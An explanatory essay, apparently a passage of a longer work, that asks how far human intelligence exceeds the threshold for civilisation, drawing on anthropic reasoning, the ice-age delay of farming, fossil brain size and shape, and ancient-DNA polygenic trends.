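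Average intelligence matters more if civilisation needs nearly everyone to learn difficult skills or follow complicated laws. In that case, a few geniuses could not make up for a population unable to use their inventions.

A third possibility is that the threshold applies to groups. A group's abilities depend on its size and on how well its members preserve and pass on what they know. A group could cross the threshold by growing, or by meeting its neighbours more often, without any change in its members' brains. We could then infer very little about individual intelligence from the date of the crossing.

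### What can we infer from our own existence?

Any species that wonders how hard it is to evolve intelligence must already have evolved it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why this complicates any inference from human evolution. The paper examines the claim that engineers should be able to build human-level intelligence because blind evolution produced it.

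Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one in 10^1000 of those planets produces it. Either way, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which an observer's existence guarantees part of what they see. Humans therefore cannot conclude from their own existence that the civilisation threshold is easy to reach.

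The absence of other civilisations on Earth does not show that human-level intelligence is hard to evolve, either. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have taken the niche of dominant tool-user and caused mass extinctions, whose victims, according to Shulman and Bostrom, include all the other hominids. If this usually happens, most civilisations will have no equally intelligent neighbours, even where such neighbours would otherwise evolve easily.

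Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observation selection. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person has a numbered room, and you discover that yours is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from some group, here everyone God created. After heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but after tails you had a 1 per cent chance. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

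Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many people. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and heads has a probability of one half.

These approaches lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. If the group consists of evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling gives no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, because all such beings come from planets where it succeeded. Self-indication favours the view that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of 10^1000, because there would then be that many times more planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so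 hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

Self-sampling, which treats humans as a random sample from all species that build civilisations, does not tell us how far humans are above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. If intelligence is usually the last requirement to arrive, most of these species were barely clever enough when they built their civilisations, and humans probably were too. If the last requirement is usually hands or climate, many of them were far above the minimum. The result therefore depends on which requirement we assume usually arrives last, and we have only one civilisation to check that assumption against.

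Treating ourselves as a random sample of individuals adds a further complication. Species with a large overshoot might build bigger or longer-lasting civilisations, in which case a random individual would be more likely to belong to one of those species than you would expect from counting civilisations.

### Clues from other animals and from dates

Other animals provide evidence that avoids the selection effect, because humans could have existed whether or not octopuses were clever. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* argues that we should look for intelligence that evolved independently of ours. Chimpanzees and gorillas do not count, because an intelligent species will tend to have intelligent relatives. Octopuses are much better evidence, because Shulman and Bostrom describe the last ancestor they share with humans as a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and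 had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use, so these abilities are probably not extremely hard to evolve from that starting point.

But no other lineage has reached the human level, which leaves several explanations open. Shulman lists three in slides on the same subject. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from that common ancestor. The step from a crow's or an octopus's intelligence to a human's may be very hard. Or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually easy to extend, which would be rare luck that every planet with observers must have had.

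Civilisation appeared after about 4 billion of the roughly 5.5 billion years in which the Earth can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing suggests that intelligent life is rare. The average time that evolution needs to produce a civilisation has no obvious connection with how long a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's history, and ours did not. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that most planets therefore become uninhabitable before a civilisation evolves.

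How long a particular step took is weak evidence of how hard it was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some locks would usually take much longer than an hour. But because successful attempts must fit all five locks into the hour, a lock that takes a million years on average would take only about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts, and so would one that takes ten hours on average.

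Evolution may have had to get through several "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the planet's habitable period. On planets where they all happen in time, they tend to be spread out. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one has occurred in the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees. If there were seven in 4 billion years, the last of which produced human-level intelligence, and the other six happened at random times, the chance that any of those six fell within the last 6 million years is about 0.9 per cent.

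The timing argument assumes that human intelligence rose through many small and likely changes, which could be true if there have been no hard steps since the split. If there has been one, a single improbable change might have taken human ancestors from below the threshold to far above it. Civilisation could then have followed almost at once, even though humans were much cleverer than the minimum. But an improbable change can also be small, so even an exact count of hard steps would not show how far above the threshold humans are.

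## Why did farming and cities appear so late?

The timing argument assumes that people farmed late because they were not clever enough to farm earlier. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2013) asked why villages, towns and cities began only in the past 10,000 years or so, when *Homo sapiens* originated about 200,000 years ago. He called this puzzle the "sapient paradox". The Moroccan fossils have since moved the origin of the species back to 300,000 years ago.

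The shorter gap between people leaving Africa and starting to farm may matter more. In the lecture *Becoming Human*, Renfrew (2006) noted that people left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and spread to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas. Their descendants everywhere share the human capacity for language, so the people who left must already have had it. Renfrew concluded that a baby born 60,000 years ago had much the same innate abilities as one born today. Language alone does not establish this, since people could have had language and still lacked something that farming requires. The places where farming began are better evidence.

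### Where farming began

Larson, Piperno and colleagues count at least 11 regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals (*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*, 2014). Dorian Fuller and Tim Denham count at least 14 and perhaps 23 in their chapter of *The Convergent Evolution of Agriculture in Humans and Insects* (edited by Schultz, Gawne and Peregrine, 2021). The table lists some of the better-dated regions.

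| Region | Early crops | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | wheat, barley | 11,500 years ago |
| Northern China | millet | 10,000 years ago |
| Yangtze valley, China | rice | 10,000 years ago |
| North-west South America | squash | 10,000 years ago |
| Mexico | squash, then maize | 10,000 years ago (squash), 9,000 (maize) |
| Eastern North America | sunflower, squash, goosefoot | 6,000–4,500 years ago |

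Some of these dates are for cultivation (planting and tending) and others are for domestication (genetic change in the plant), and the two can be thousands of years apart. *Multiple waves of westward dry-land agriculture expansions along the East Silk Road* puts the start of Chinese millet cultivation at around 10,000 years ago, while *Unravelling domestication* describes the millets as beginning to adapt to human surroundings by 6,500 years ago. The list is also incomplete, since people in the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa and probably highland New Guinea started farming independently too. Larson and colleagues single out two periods, one from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another from 7,000 to 4,000 years ago.

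In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) give two reasons to think the best-studied regions did not learn farming from each other. Each began by farming local plants, with no early trace of crops from elsewhere, and none had farming neighbours at the time.

If eleven populations had each been equally likely to start farming at any time in the past 50,000 years, the probability of all eleven starting within the same 8,000 years would be about one in ten million. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, even though this figure exaggerates the coincidence. Nobody lived in the Americas for much of that time, and news of farming may have reached some of the eleven populations.

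So these populations probably had something in common that determined when they began farming. It could have been a slow process that started among their shared ancestors. For example, their numbers might have grown until hunting could no longer feed them, or they might have gradually learned enough about plants to farm. Richerson and colleagues reject both ideas because either process would have led to farming much too early. By their calculation, a population at 1 per cent of the number its land can feed, with a maximum growth rate of 1 per cent a year, reaches 99 per cent in about 920 years, so people would have been short of food tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Learning about plants would also have been too quick. Excavations at Jarmo, an early village in the Zagros foothills, suggest that about 4,000 years was enough to go from ordinary hunting and gathering to village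 farming.

The remaining explanation is something that affected all of them, and the end of the ice age is the obvious candidate. If so, their common ancestors were probably clever enough to farm tens of thousands of years before anyone did.

### Farming in an ice age

The present warm period, the Holocene, began about 11,600 years ago. Richerson and colleagues propose that farming was impossible in the glacial period before it, partly because plants grew badly. Air trapped in Antarctic ice contains about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the last glacial and about 250 from the start of the Holocene. Within this range, plants grow more slowly when there is less carbon dioxide. Fossil leaves from the glacial have more pores, which let in more carbon dioxide but also lose more water. Water was already scarce over large areas, and dust in Greenland ice is one sign of the dry climate.

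Richerson and colleagues think that rapid swings in climate were probably an even greater obstacle, though they say they cannot tell which factor mattered most. Oxygen isotopes in Greenland ice record past temperatures, in places finely enough to distinguish single decades. They show that during the last glacial period the climate swung sharply over centuries and millennia, with spikes of warmth or cold that lasted only a decade or two.

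Greenland's interior could never have been farmed, so climate records from further south matter more. In the Santa Barbara Basin off California, the bottom water often has too little oxygen for burrowing animals, so the layers of mud stay undisturbed. These layers record swings in water temperature of about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Sediments from the Arabian Sea, the tropical Atlantic and a lake in southern Italy show similar patterns.

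Even in today's climate, bad weather destroys perhaps 10 per cent of a country's crops. Richerson and colleagues estimate that ice-age farmers would have had crippling losses in most years, and that the kind of flood or drought that now happens once a century would have happened perhaps once a decade. This assumes that ice-age weather further south was more variable than today's by about as much as it was in Greenland. Stored grain can get people through a winter, but not through a run of failed harvests. Foragers cope better because they can switch foods. In California, people who lived on acorns gathered from less favoured kinds of oak when the best ones failed.

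A cold spell called the Younger Dryas, from 12,900 to 11,600 years ago, provides a partial test of whether an unstable climate or a shortage of carbon dioxide delayed farming. In the warm period before it, the Natufians, a people of the eastern Mediterranean, had settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When the climate became cold and unstable again, they went back to moving around. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, so a shortage of it cannot explain why they stopped living in villages.

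Other archaeologists think that hardship in the Younger Dryas drove the Natufians to plant their first crops. Richerson and colleagues reply that the last glacial had about fifteen similar downturns, and none of them led to farming. Hardship was also not needed everywhere. People in northeast China settled down and began to cultivate plants in good times, according to *Sedentism and plant cultivation in northeast China emerged during affluent conditions*.

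### Why farming spread

Once farming was possible, it spread through what Richerson and colleagues call a competitive ratchet. Farmers get more food from the same land, so more of them can live on it, and they can buy out, absorb or drive off their neighbours. Hunter-gatherers may win some of these contests, but over time they lose land to people who use it more intensively. Farming reached Europe's Atlantic coast about 4,000 years after it began in south-west Asia.

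This explains why the paper calls farming "compulsory" in the long run, but adopting it can take thousands of years. The Jōmon people of Japan lived in settled villages by 11,000 years ago and ate many wild plants, yet sophisticated farming arrived only about 2,500 years ago, with rice from the mainland. Australia and most of western North America, including California, had no farming before Europeans came. SciTechDaily's *Ancient DNA Reveals Europe's Last Hunter-Gatherers Survived Thousands of Years Longer* reports that people in the wetlands of Belgium and the Netherlands took up parts of farming from about 4500 BCE but kept many of their old ways, and much of their hunter-gatherer ancestry, for another 2,000 years.

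### How fast farming could develop

The climate explanation works only if developing farming takes longer than the calm spells of the ice age but much less time than the tens of thousands of years that modern humans lived through it. If people could do it in a century, they would have farmed in any calm century of the ice age and given up when the weather turned, and if they needed 100,000 years, they would still be hunting and gathering now.

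The 4,000 years at Jarmo fit this condition, because the glacial climate changed sharply over a millennium or less. Slower regions fit too. Californians never took up farming, but grindstones for seeds became important after 4,500 years ago, and mortars for acorns after 2,800 years ago. If people had been moving towards farming even that slowly during the ice age, archaeologists should have found similar traces.

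Research since 2001 has made the slow pace more plausible, at least for cereals. Wild wheat scatters its ripe seeds, while domesticated wheat holds on to them until harvest. Larson and colleagues, including Richerson, report that wheat, barley and rice took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to complete this change. But some crops may have changed faster. One kind of squash lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first signs of domestication, which might have been quick enough to happen within one of the longer calm spells.

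Domestication also required less planning than one might expect. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, describe a shift over the past decade towards the view that early domestication was slow and unconscious. Someone who cuts cereals with a sickle loses the seeds that fall and brings home those that cling to the stalk. If they sow some of these, the next crop's seeds will cling slightly better, whether or not they notice. Archäologie Online's *Neue Einblicke in die frühesten Phasen der Getreidedomestizierung* reports a study which found that cereal grains grew larger 11,000 years ago more because of growing conditions than because of human selection.

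Ants, termites and beetles evolved farming at least 15 times, according to Schultz and colleagues, without any insect having to invent it. This makes it less likely that human farming had to wait for someone clever enough to think of it. But insects evolved farming genetically, while people had to learn from each other, which takes abilities that an ant does not need.

People were also experimenting with plants long before the first farms. *Layered habitats* cites evidence of trial cultivation at a 23,000-year-old camp on the Sea of Galilee, at the height of the ice age. If those people were planting cereals, they understood enough to begin farming more than 11,000 years before it took hold.

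JNS's *Israeli researchers find evidence of grain cultivation 15,000 years ago* reports on a 2026 study in which Iris Gruman-Yaroslavsky and colleagues examined 158 Natufian sickle blades from two sites under a microscope. To compare the wear, they made 22 sickles and used them to harvest wild cereals at different stages of ripeness. All the ancient blades had cut cereals, some half-ripe and some riper, which suggests harvests spread over several weeks. The researchers call this an early form of cultivation, because cutting plants before they drop their seeds leaves fewer seeds to grow the next year, and people could have made up for this by sowing. That is plausible, but the wear on the blades isn't direct evidence that people sowed cereals.

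### Harsh seasons and stored food

A stable climate does not explain why farming began in some places and not others. The economist Andrea Matranga objects that people near the equator had lived in warm conditions for tens of thousands of years without farming. Matranga proposes in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that stronger seasons led people to settle down and store food, which made farming much easier to invent.

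The argument starts with a simple model in which a band of foragers can use a hill and a valley. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, where γ is the extra food from moving there for the winter. Nomads spend July on the hill and December in the valley. Settlers stay on the hill and store the July surplus, so they eat 1 unit in each season. The band values a steady diet, which the model represents by adding the logarithms of the amounts eaten in the two seasons. Nomads are therefore better off only if (1 + σ) × (1 − σ + γ) is greater than 1.

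With γ = 0.2 and mild seasons (σ = 0.3), nomads eat 1.3 and 0.9 units. The product is 1.17, so the band keeps moving. With σ = 0.6, they eat 1.6 and 0.6 units. The product falls to 0.96, so the band settles, even though settling cuts its total food from 2.2 units to 2.

Skeletons are consistent with this trade-off. The first farmers were generally shorter than the foragers before them, which suggests they ate less or worse on average. But their bones usually have fewer Harris lines, marks that form when a child starts growing again after a spell of hunger or illness. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley had an average of 11 lines each. The early farmers there were about 3 centimetres shorter but averaged only four lines.

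To test the idea worldwide, Matranga used a computer simulation of the climate over the past 22,000 years. The simulation divides the land into cells of 3.75 degrees of latitude and longitude, and 587 of them were warm and wet enough to include. Matranga combined this with the dates when farming started in 160 countries and the dates of seven independent inventions of farming. In the preferred analysis, an extra 8°C of difference between summer and winter temperatures is associated with farming starting about 1,500 years earlier, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 1,000.

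Matranga also estimated the chance that people in a cell would invent farming in a given 500-year period. It was about 1 in 20,000 with no temperature difference between seasons, 1 in 2,600 at the average difference of 12°C, and 1 in 77 in the most seasonal places. These estimates are based on very few inventions (seven). In comparisons between places in the same neighbourhood, the link with temperature is also weaker, and seasonal rainfall is the better predictor.

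More detailed evidence from 750 archaeological sites in Europe and western Asia also links strong seasons with earlier farming. For these sites, Matranga had to use climate data from 1950 to 2000 and assume that places with stronger seasons in that period also had stronger seasons in prehistory.

Year-to-year variation in temperature may matter too. Ashraf and Michalopoulos (2013), in *Climatic Fluctuations and the Diffusion of Agriculture*, find that people took up farming earliest where temperatures varied moderately. They suggest that people in a constant climate had little reason to try new foods, while extreme swings destroyed the resources they were experimenting with. Their main temperature data come from the twentieth century, so their study has the same problem as Matranga's. Their result fits Richerson's view that extreme swings prevented farming, but it also suggests that some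 variation helped.

### The warm period without farms

Nobody farmed in the last interglacial, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, although it lasted longer than the Holocene has so far. *Climate change and the origins of agriculture* (1995) describes a common reason for rejecting climate as a cause of farming, which is that the ice age before last ended in a similar way without any cultural response.

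A shortage of carbon dioxide cannot explain why farming did not appear during the last interglacial, the warm period before the most recent ice age. Richerson and colleagues report that carbon dioxide levels were higher then than in the Holocene and stayed high for about 20,000 years. They suggest that the climate may have been less stable, but the evidence is mixed. An Antarctic ice core shows a short peak of warmth instead of a long plateau. One Greenland core suggests large swings, but a core drilled nearby conflicts with it. Other records suggest a stable period from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago, long enough for farming to develop at the speed it did in south-west Asia.

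Matranga's theory does not solve the problem either. The simulation covers only the past 22,000 years, and Matranga describes the seasonal sunlight of 12,000 years ago as unprecedented in the previous 50,000 years. Neither period reaches back to the last interglacial, about 127,000 years ago. Northern seasons were even stronger then than when farming began, because the Earth's orbit was more elongated and the northern summer came when the planet was near the sun. If strong seasons and warmth were enough, people should have started farming then.

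Farming and cities may have appeared late because there were too few people in too few places. *Homo sapiens* lived mostly in Africa, and farming south of the Sahara began late even in the Holocene. But some lived in what is now Israel, close to where farming later began. Richerson and colleagues calculate that a population of 10,000 growing at up to 1 per cent a year could fill the Old World in about 1,400 years, so lack of time to multiply is a poor explanation for small numbers. Disease or a poor food supply could still have kept numbers low, leaving fewer inventors.

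Fewer populations also meant fewer chances for farming to start. The Jōmon went more than 8,000 years without sophisticated farming, and Australians never took it up, although both had modern minds and a Holocene climate. If only a few groups lived in suitable places during the interglacial, the absence of farms would not be very surprising. It is harder to explain why archaeologists have found none of the tools from that period that people use when they start to rely heavily on plants, since even the regions slowest to move toward farming in the Holocene left such traces.

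Richerson and colleagues, the leading defenders of the climate explanation, concede that people in the last interglacial were very likely "neither cognitively nor culturally capable" of developing farming, which would mean that climate was not the only obstacle. Their evidence is that people still behaved in archaic ways, but simple tools could result from either less capable minds or less accumulated knowledge. By the start of the Holocene, people had been using the basic technology for gathering and processing plants for at least 10,000 years. As far as anyone knows, people entering the last interglacial had no comparable experience.

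Climate therefore gives a good reason why people who could already farm did not do so between about 50,000 and 11,600 years ago, but not why nobody farmed 125,000 years ago. If people then lacked the intelligence to farm, human ancestors crossed the civilisation threshold between about 130,000 and 50,000 years ago. At the constant rate of progress used earlier, people would now be above that threshold by 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of the intelligence gained since the split from chimpanzees. That is four to eleven times the figure for a threshold crossed just before the first farms, and it could be larger still if people 125,000 years ago lacked only knowledge.

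### From farms to cities

Farming was not enough to produce cities. Mesopotamia's first cities appeared 5,500 to 6,000 years after the first farms in south-west Asia, which is about as long as the time from those cities to today. The climate was fairly stable throughout, so the end of the ice age cannot explain this second delay.

The interval between farming and cities was different elsewhere. Renfrew describes vast urban centres in Mesoamerica by the first millennium CE, about 7,000 years after people in Mexico domesticated maize. But the interval depends on what counts as farming. Richerson and colleagues note that Mexicans grew squash for about 4,000 years while still mostly hunting and gathering, and began to farm fully only with maize and beans. Cities appeared roughly 4,000 years after that. In highland New Guinea, people farmed for thousands of years without building cities.

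In eastern North America, people had grown local plants for thousands of years before maize suddenly replaced several of them about 1,100 years ago. Cahokia, the largest ancient settlement north of Mexico, grew near the Mississippi soon afterwards. This suggests that a crop's productivity can matter more than how long people have been farming.

These differences make it unlikely that a rise in intelligence determined when the first cities appeared. People in all these places had whatever ability farming required, but some took a few thousand years to go on to build cities, others took longer, and some have not done so yet.

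Renfrew suggests that people in western Asia first had to develop shared ideas such as property and measurable value. Owning a herd, a field or a house full of grain raises questions about who may use it and who inherits it. Trade in such goods is easier with agreed weights, like the stone cubes that people used in the Indus Valley about 4,000 years ago. Renfrew does not think every society followed this path, and notes that Mesoamericans developed calendars more precise than any in Europe or China before the telescope. He does not estimate how long such ideas take to develop. Even a very clever person could not have established them alone, because a standard weight is useful only if other people accept it.

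## Did human minds change between the first Homo sapiens and the first cities?

If people 125,000 years ago were not clever enough to farm, human minds must have improved within roughly the next 75,000 years. Skulls preserve the brain's size and rough outer shape, and DNA from old bones shows which gene variants people carried. Both are indirect evidence of ability, and the largest study of ancient DNA goes back only 18,000 years.

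### Brain size

Researchers measure ancient brains from endocasts, which are casts or scans of the inside of the braincase. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, examined endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils and found that brain size was already within the present-day range 300,000 years ago. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, collected measurements of 136 skulls dating from 300,000 to 11,700 years ago. The average volume was 1,458 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 140, and there was no trend over time. Neanderthals of the last ice age had almost exactly the same average.

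The human brain did not grow between the first Homo sapiens and the start of farming. If intelligence depended only on brain size, people 300,000 years ago would have been clever enough to farm.

Average brain size may even have fallen since the ice age. DeSilva and some of the same colleagues argued in 2021 that it fell between 5,000 and 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in large societies could rely on what others knew and so manage with smaller brains, which use less energy. They compared this to ants, whose brains have sometimes shrunk as their societies became more complex.

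Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data could not show this. Of 987 specimens, 578 were in the most recent 100-year category, and only 23 were from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as Algeria, England and China, so a difference between populations could look like a change over time. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the *Homo sapiens* skulls from each century, gave every century equal weight, and found no shrinkage over the past 30,000 or 300,000 years.

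DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives a century with one unusual skull as much influence as a century with hundreds. They compared their ice-age skulls with three sets of modern measurements, one covering 5,288 skulls from 122 populations. They concluded that brains had shrunk by 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, or about one standard deviation. They also cite studies of single regions, including one of 718 male skulls from China that found a 7 per cent reduction since the Bronze Age. These regional studies are a better answer to the objection about mixed populations. Some shrinkage seems likely, but its date is still uncertain.

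It is less clear what smaller brains would mean for ability. People's bodies also became smaller after the ice age, which may explain part of the decrease in brain size. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) cites the fact that technology advanced while brains shrank as evidence against a link between brain size and technological success. But knowledge can accumulate even if each person becomes slightly less able.

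Specific cases also show that brain size is a poor guide to intelligence. DeSilva and colleagues put Albert Einstein's brain at about 1,291 cubic centimetres, slightly below the modern average. *Homo floresiensis*, a human species about a metre tall that lived on an Indonesian island, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to a chimpanzee's, but it made sophisticated tools, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024).

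### Rounder skulls

The braincase did change shape, from long and low in the earliest *Homo sapiens* to round in people today. Neubauer and colleagues found that the shape changed gradually and reached the present-day range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. They note that signs of modern behaviour emerged in the archaeological record over the same period. A defender of the timing argument could cite these dates, because they fall mostly between the last interglacial, when nobody farmed, and the time when people were probably already able to farm.

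But the brain is not the only thing that shapes a skull. Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, suspected that the large faces of early humans had stretched their braincases. They tested this by comparing children with adults. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. If early humans' brains were shaped differently from ours, their children's braincases should already look different from those of modern children.

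Zollikofer and colleagues digitally restored the skulls of an adult and a child of six or seven from Herto in Ethiopia, both about 160,000 years old. They compared these skulls and more recent fossils from two other sites with the skulls of modern people. The braincases of the fossil adults differed significantly in shape from those of modern adults (p = 0.002), but those of the fossil children did not differ significantly from those of modern children (p = 0.36). The team concluded that the human brain has not evolved substantially in the past 200,000 years.

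That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because Zollikofer and colleagues had only three fossil children, all at the edge of the modern range. A sample that small could easily miss a modest difference in brain shape. Face size also does not explain everything, since the adults from Herto and from Qafzeh, one of the other sites, still fell outside the range of living adults after the team allowed for it.

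Even if the brain did become rounder, people may not have become cleverer. Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024), in *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, looked for a connection between the two in living people. They scored brain scans of nearly 34,000 adults by their position on a line from the average Neanderthal shape to the average modern one, and found gene variants associated with the score in 28 regions of the genome.

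Next, they calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the same variants affect two traits. Roundness had a genetic correlation of 0.17 with reading and language skills, and no significant correlation with general cognitive performance. This is weak support for a link with language and none for a link with general intelligence. The comparison also covers only people alive today, all of whom have rounder brains than Neanderthals did. It would miss variants that changed everyone's brain long ago, because everyone now has them.

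Simon Fisher and Philipp Gunz, who worked on this study and an earlier one, write in *Frequently asked questions* (2018) that there is no reason to expect a simple correlation between brain shape and behaviour, and that their results do not imply that modern humans were smarter than Neanderthals. They study roundness because it might provide clues to changes in the brain's wiring, which does not fossilise. Human minds could have changed a great deal after 300,000 years ago without leaving any sign in the skulls.

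### A trend in ancient DNA

Ancient DNA gives more detail about a much shorter period. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring parts of Asia over the past 18,000 years. It included new data for 10,016 of them and added 6,438 modern people for comparison.

One measure researchers have studied is the polygenic score, a sum over many gene variants, each weighted by its statistical association with a trait today. For example, if people with one copy of a variant tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests, each copy adds a small amount to the polygenic score for intelligence. Researchers can calculate this score for someone who died 8,000 years ago, without any test results.

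A change in the average score does not by itself show natural selection. If people with a higher average score migrated into Europe, the European average would rise even if nobody's genes affected how many children they had. Akbari and colleagues dealt with this by fitting the following model:

score = α + γ × t + g + e

Here t is the date when a person lived, in units of ten thousand years, and α is a constant. The term g is the part of the score expected from the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the data, and e is the remaining error. The trend, γ, is therefore the change over time that ancestry does not explain, measured in standard deviations of the score among modern people.

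The score for height had an extremely strong trend over time, but the trend was no longer significant after the correction for ancestry. Akbari and colleagues also recalculated each score 100 times, randomly switching the variants' effects between positive and negative, to see how large a trend could arise by chance, and adjusted their results accordingly.

The table gives some of the trends that remained, with their standard errors.

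| Polygenic score | Change per 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|
| Darker skin | −1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |

The rise in the intelligence score comes from many parts of the genome rather than a few important genes. For intelligence, income and schooling, Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the trend stopped being significant. These three scores rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trends approach zero. Selection has sometimes gone the other way, as in Iceland, where it lowered the score for schooling over the past century.

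Akbari and colleagues checked the trend for schooling in two other ways, because that trait had the most data. First, they replaced the European weights with weights from studies of East Asians. Errors caused by ancient migrations within Europe should not affect these weights, and the trend remained (p = 0.00007). Second, they used weights from studies of families, which separate a variant's effect on the person who carries it from the effects of being raised by parents who carry it. The trend was again positive, but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.027), partly because family studies are small. These checks make it likely that selection favoured variants now associated with schooling, but they support the trend in the intelligence score only indirectly.

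The score for brain volume did not change significantly, even though some of the same variants affect both brain volume and schooling. Like the skulls, this result gives no sign that brains grew. But if genetic changes shrank brains by a whole standard deviation, the score should probably have fallen, so the result is also some evidence against a genetic explanation.

### What the intelligence score means

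A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the polygenic score predicts a smaller rise in intelligence, because the score accounts for only part of the variation in test results. If it accounts for 5 per cent, for example, its correlation with the results is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The predicted rise in test results is then about 0.17 standard deviations, or 2.5 IQ points, rather than the 11 points that a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the test results themselves would represent.

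The true change could be larger if selection also favoured helpful variants that the score leaves out. It could also be zero, because the weights come from people in industrial societies and the same variants may have had different effects on early farmers.

We also don't know which trait selection favoured. For most of the period, nobody went to school or took intelligence tests, so the variants must have spread for some other reason. Akbari and colleagues split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a part for other characteristics that help people stay in education. Both rose, with no significant difference between them. Variants that raise the intelligence score also tend to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes and related traits, so selection may have favoured a healthier metabolism and raised the intelligence score as a side effect.

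The Broad Institute, where several of the researchers work, warns in its summary of the research, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, that the results do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter.

These results also cannot be used to rank populations. Akbari and colleagues did not measure trends in East Asia, Africa or the Americas, so their data don't show whether the score rose faster, slower or at the same rate there. David Reich, the senior author, expects future studies to find that selection acted on some of the same traits in many parts of the world. Comparing populations' scores directly would not work either, because weights estimated in one population predict less accurately in another.

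### How far above the threshold?

These findings allow a rough estimate of overshoot, which is the average rate at which ability rose multiplied by the time since people crossed the civilisation threshold. Neither the rate nor the time is known, but brain growth gives one possible rate. Early members of the genus *Homo* had brains of about 600 cubic centimetres some 1.8 million years ago, and a typical brain today is about 1,350, an average gain of 125 cubic centimetres every 300,000 years. The standard deviation among people today is 130 cubic centimetres, so brain size grew by about one standard deviation every 300,000 years.

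Other reasonable figures change this rate only moderately. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* puts the starting size at 450 cubic centimetres and the period of growth at 3 million years, which gives a slower rate. The rate is faster if brains grew from 600 cubic centimetres to the ice-age average of 1,458 and stopped growing 300,000 years ago. The standard deviations that DeSilva and colleagues report for modern samples of individual skulls include 123 and 154 cubic centimetres. Together, these figures give growth of 0.6 to 1.4 standard deviations every 300,000 years.

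The ancient DNA gives a much faster rate, 0.74 standard deviations of the intelligence score per 10,000 years. The next table applies both rates to four possible dates for crossing the threshold.

| Threshold crossed | Overshoot at the rate of brain growth | Overshoot at the ancient-DNA rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| 50,000 years ago | 0.16 | 3.7 |
| 130,000 years ago | 0.42 | 9.6 |
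| 300,000 years ago | 0.96 | 22 |

The first column of results is in standard deviations of brain size, and the second is in standard deviations of a polygenic score. Neither measures intelligence, so the columns show only how much the answer depends on which rate is used.

The figure of 22 is not credible. It would put the average person of 300,000 years ago further below today's average than anyone now alive, and it extends a trend that faded within the period Akbari and colleagues studied. They also give a reason to think that selection in general was unusual in the past 10,000 years. Among the variants with the clearest signs of selection, the median strength of selection was 0.86 per cent. By their model, a variant favoured that strongly would rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent frequency in about 62,000 years. If so many variants had been under steady selection of that strength for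 tens of thousands of years, populations in different parts of the world should now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at only a handful.

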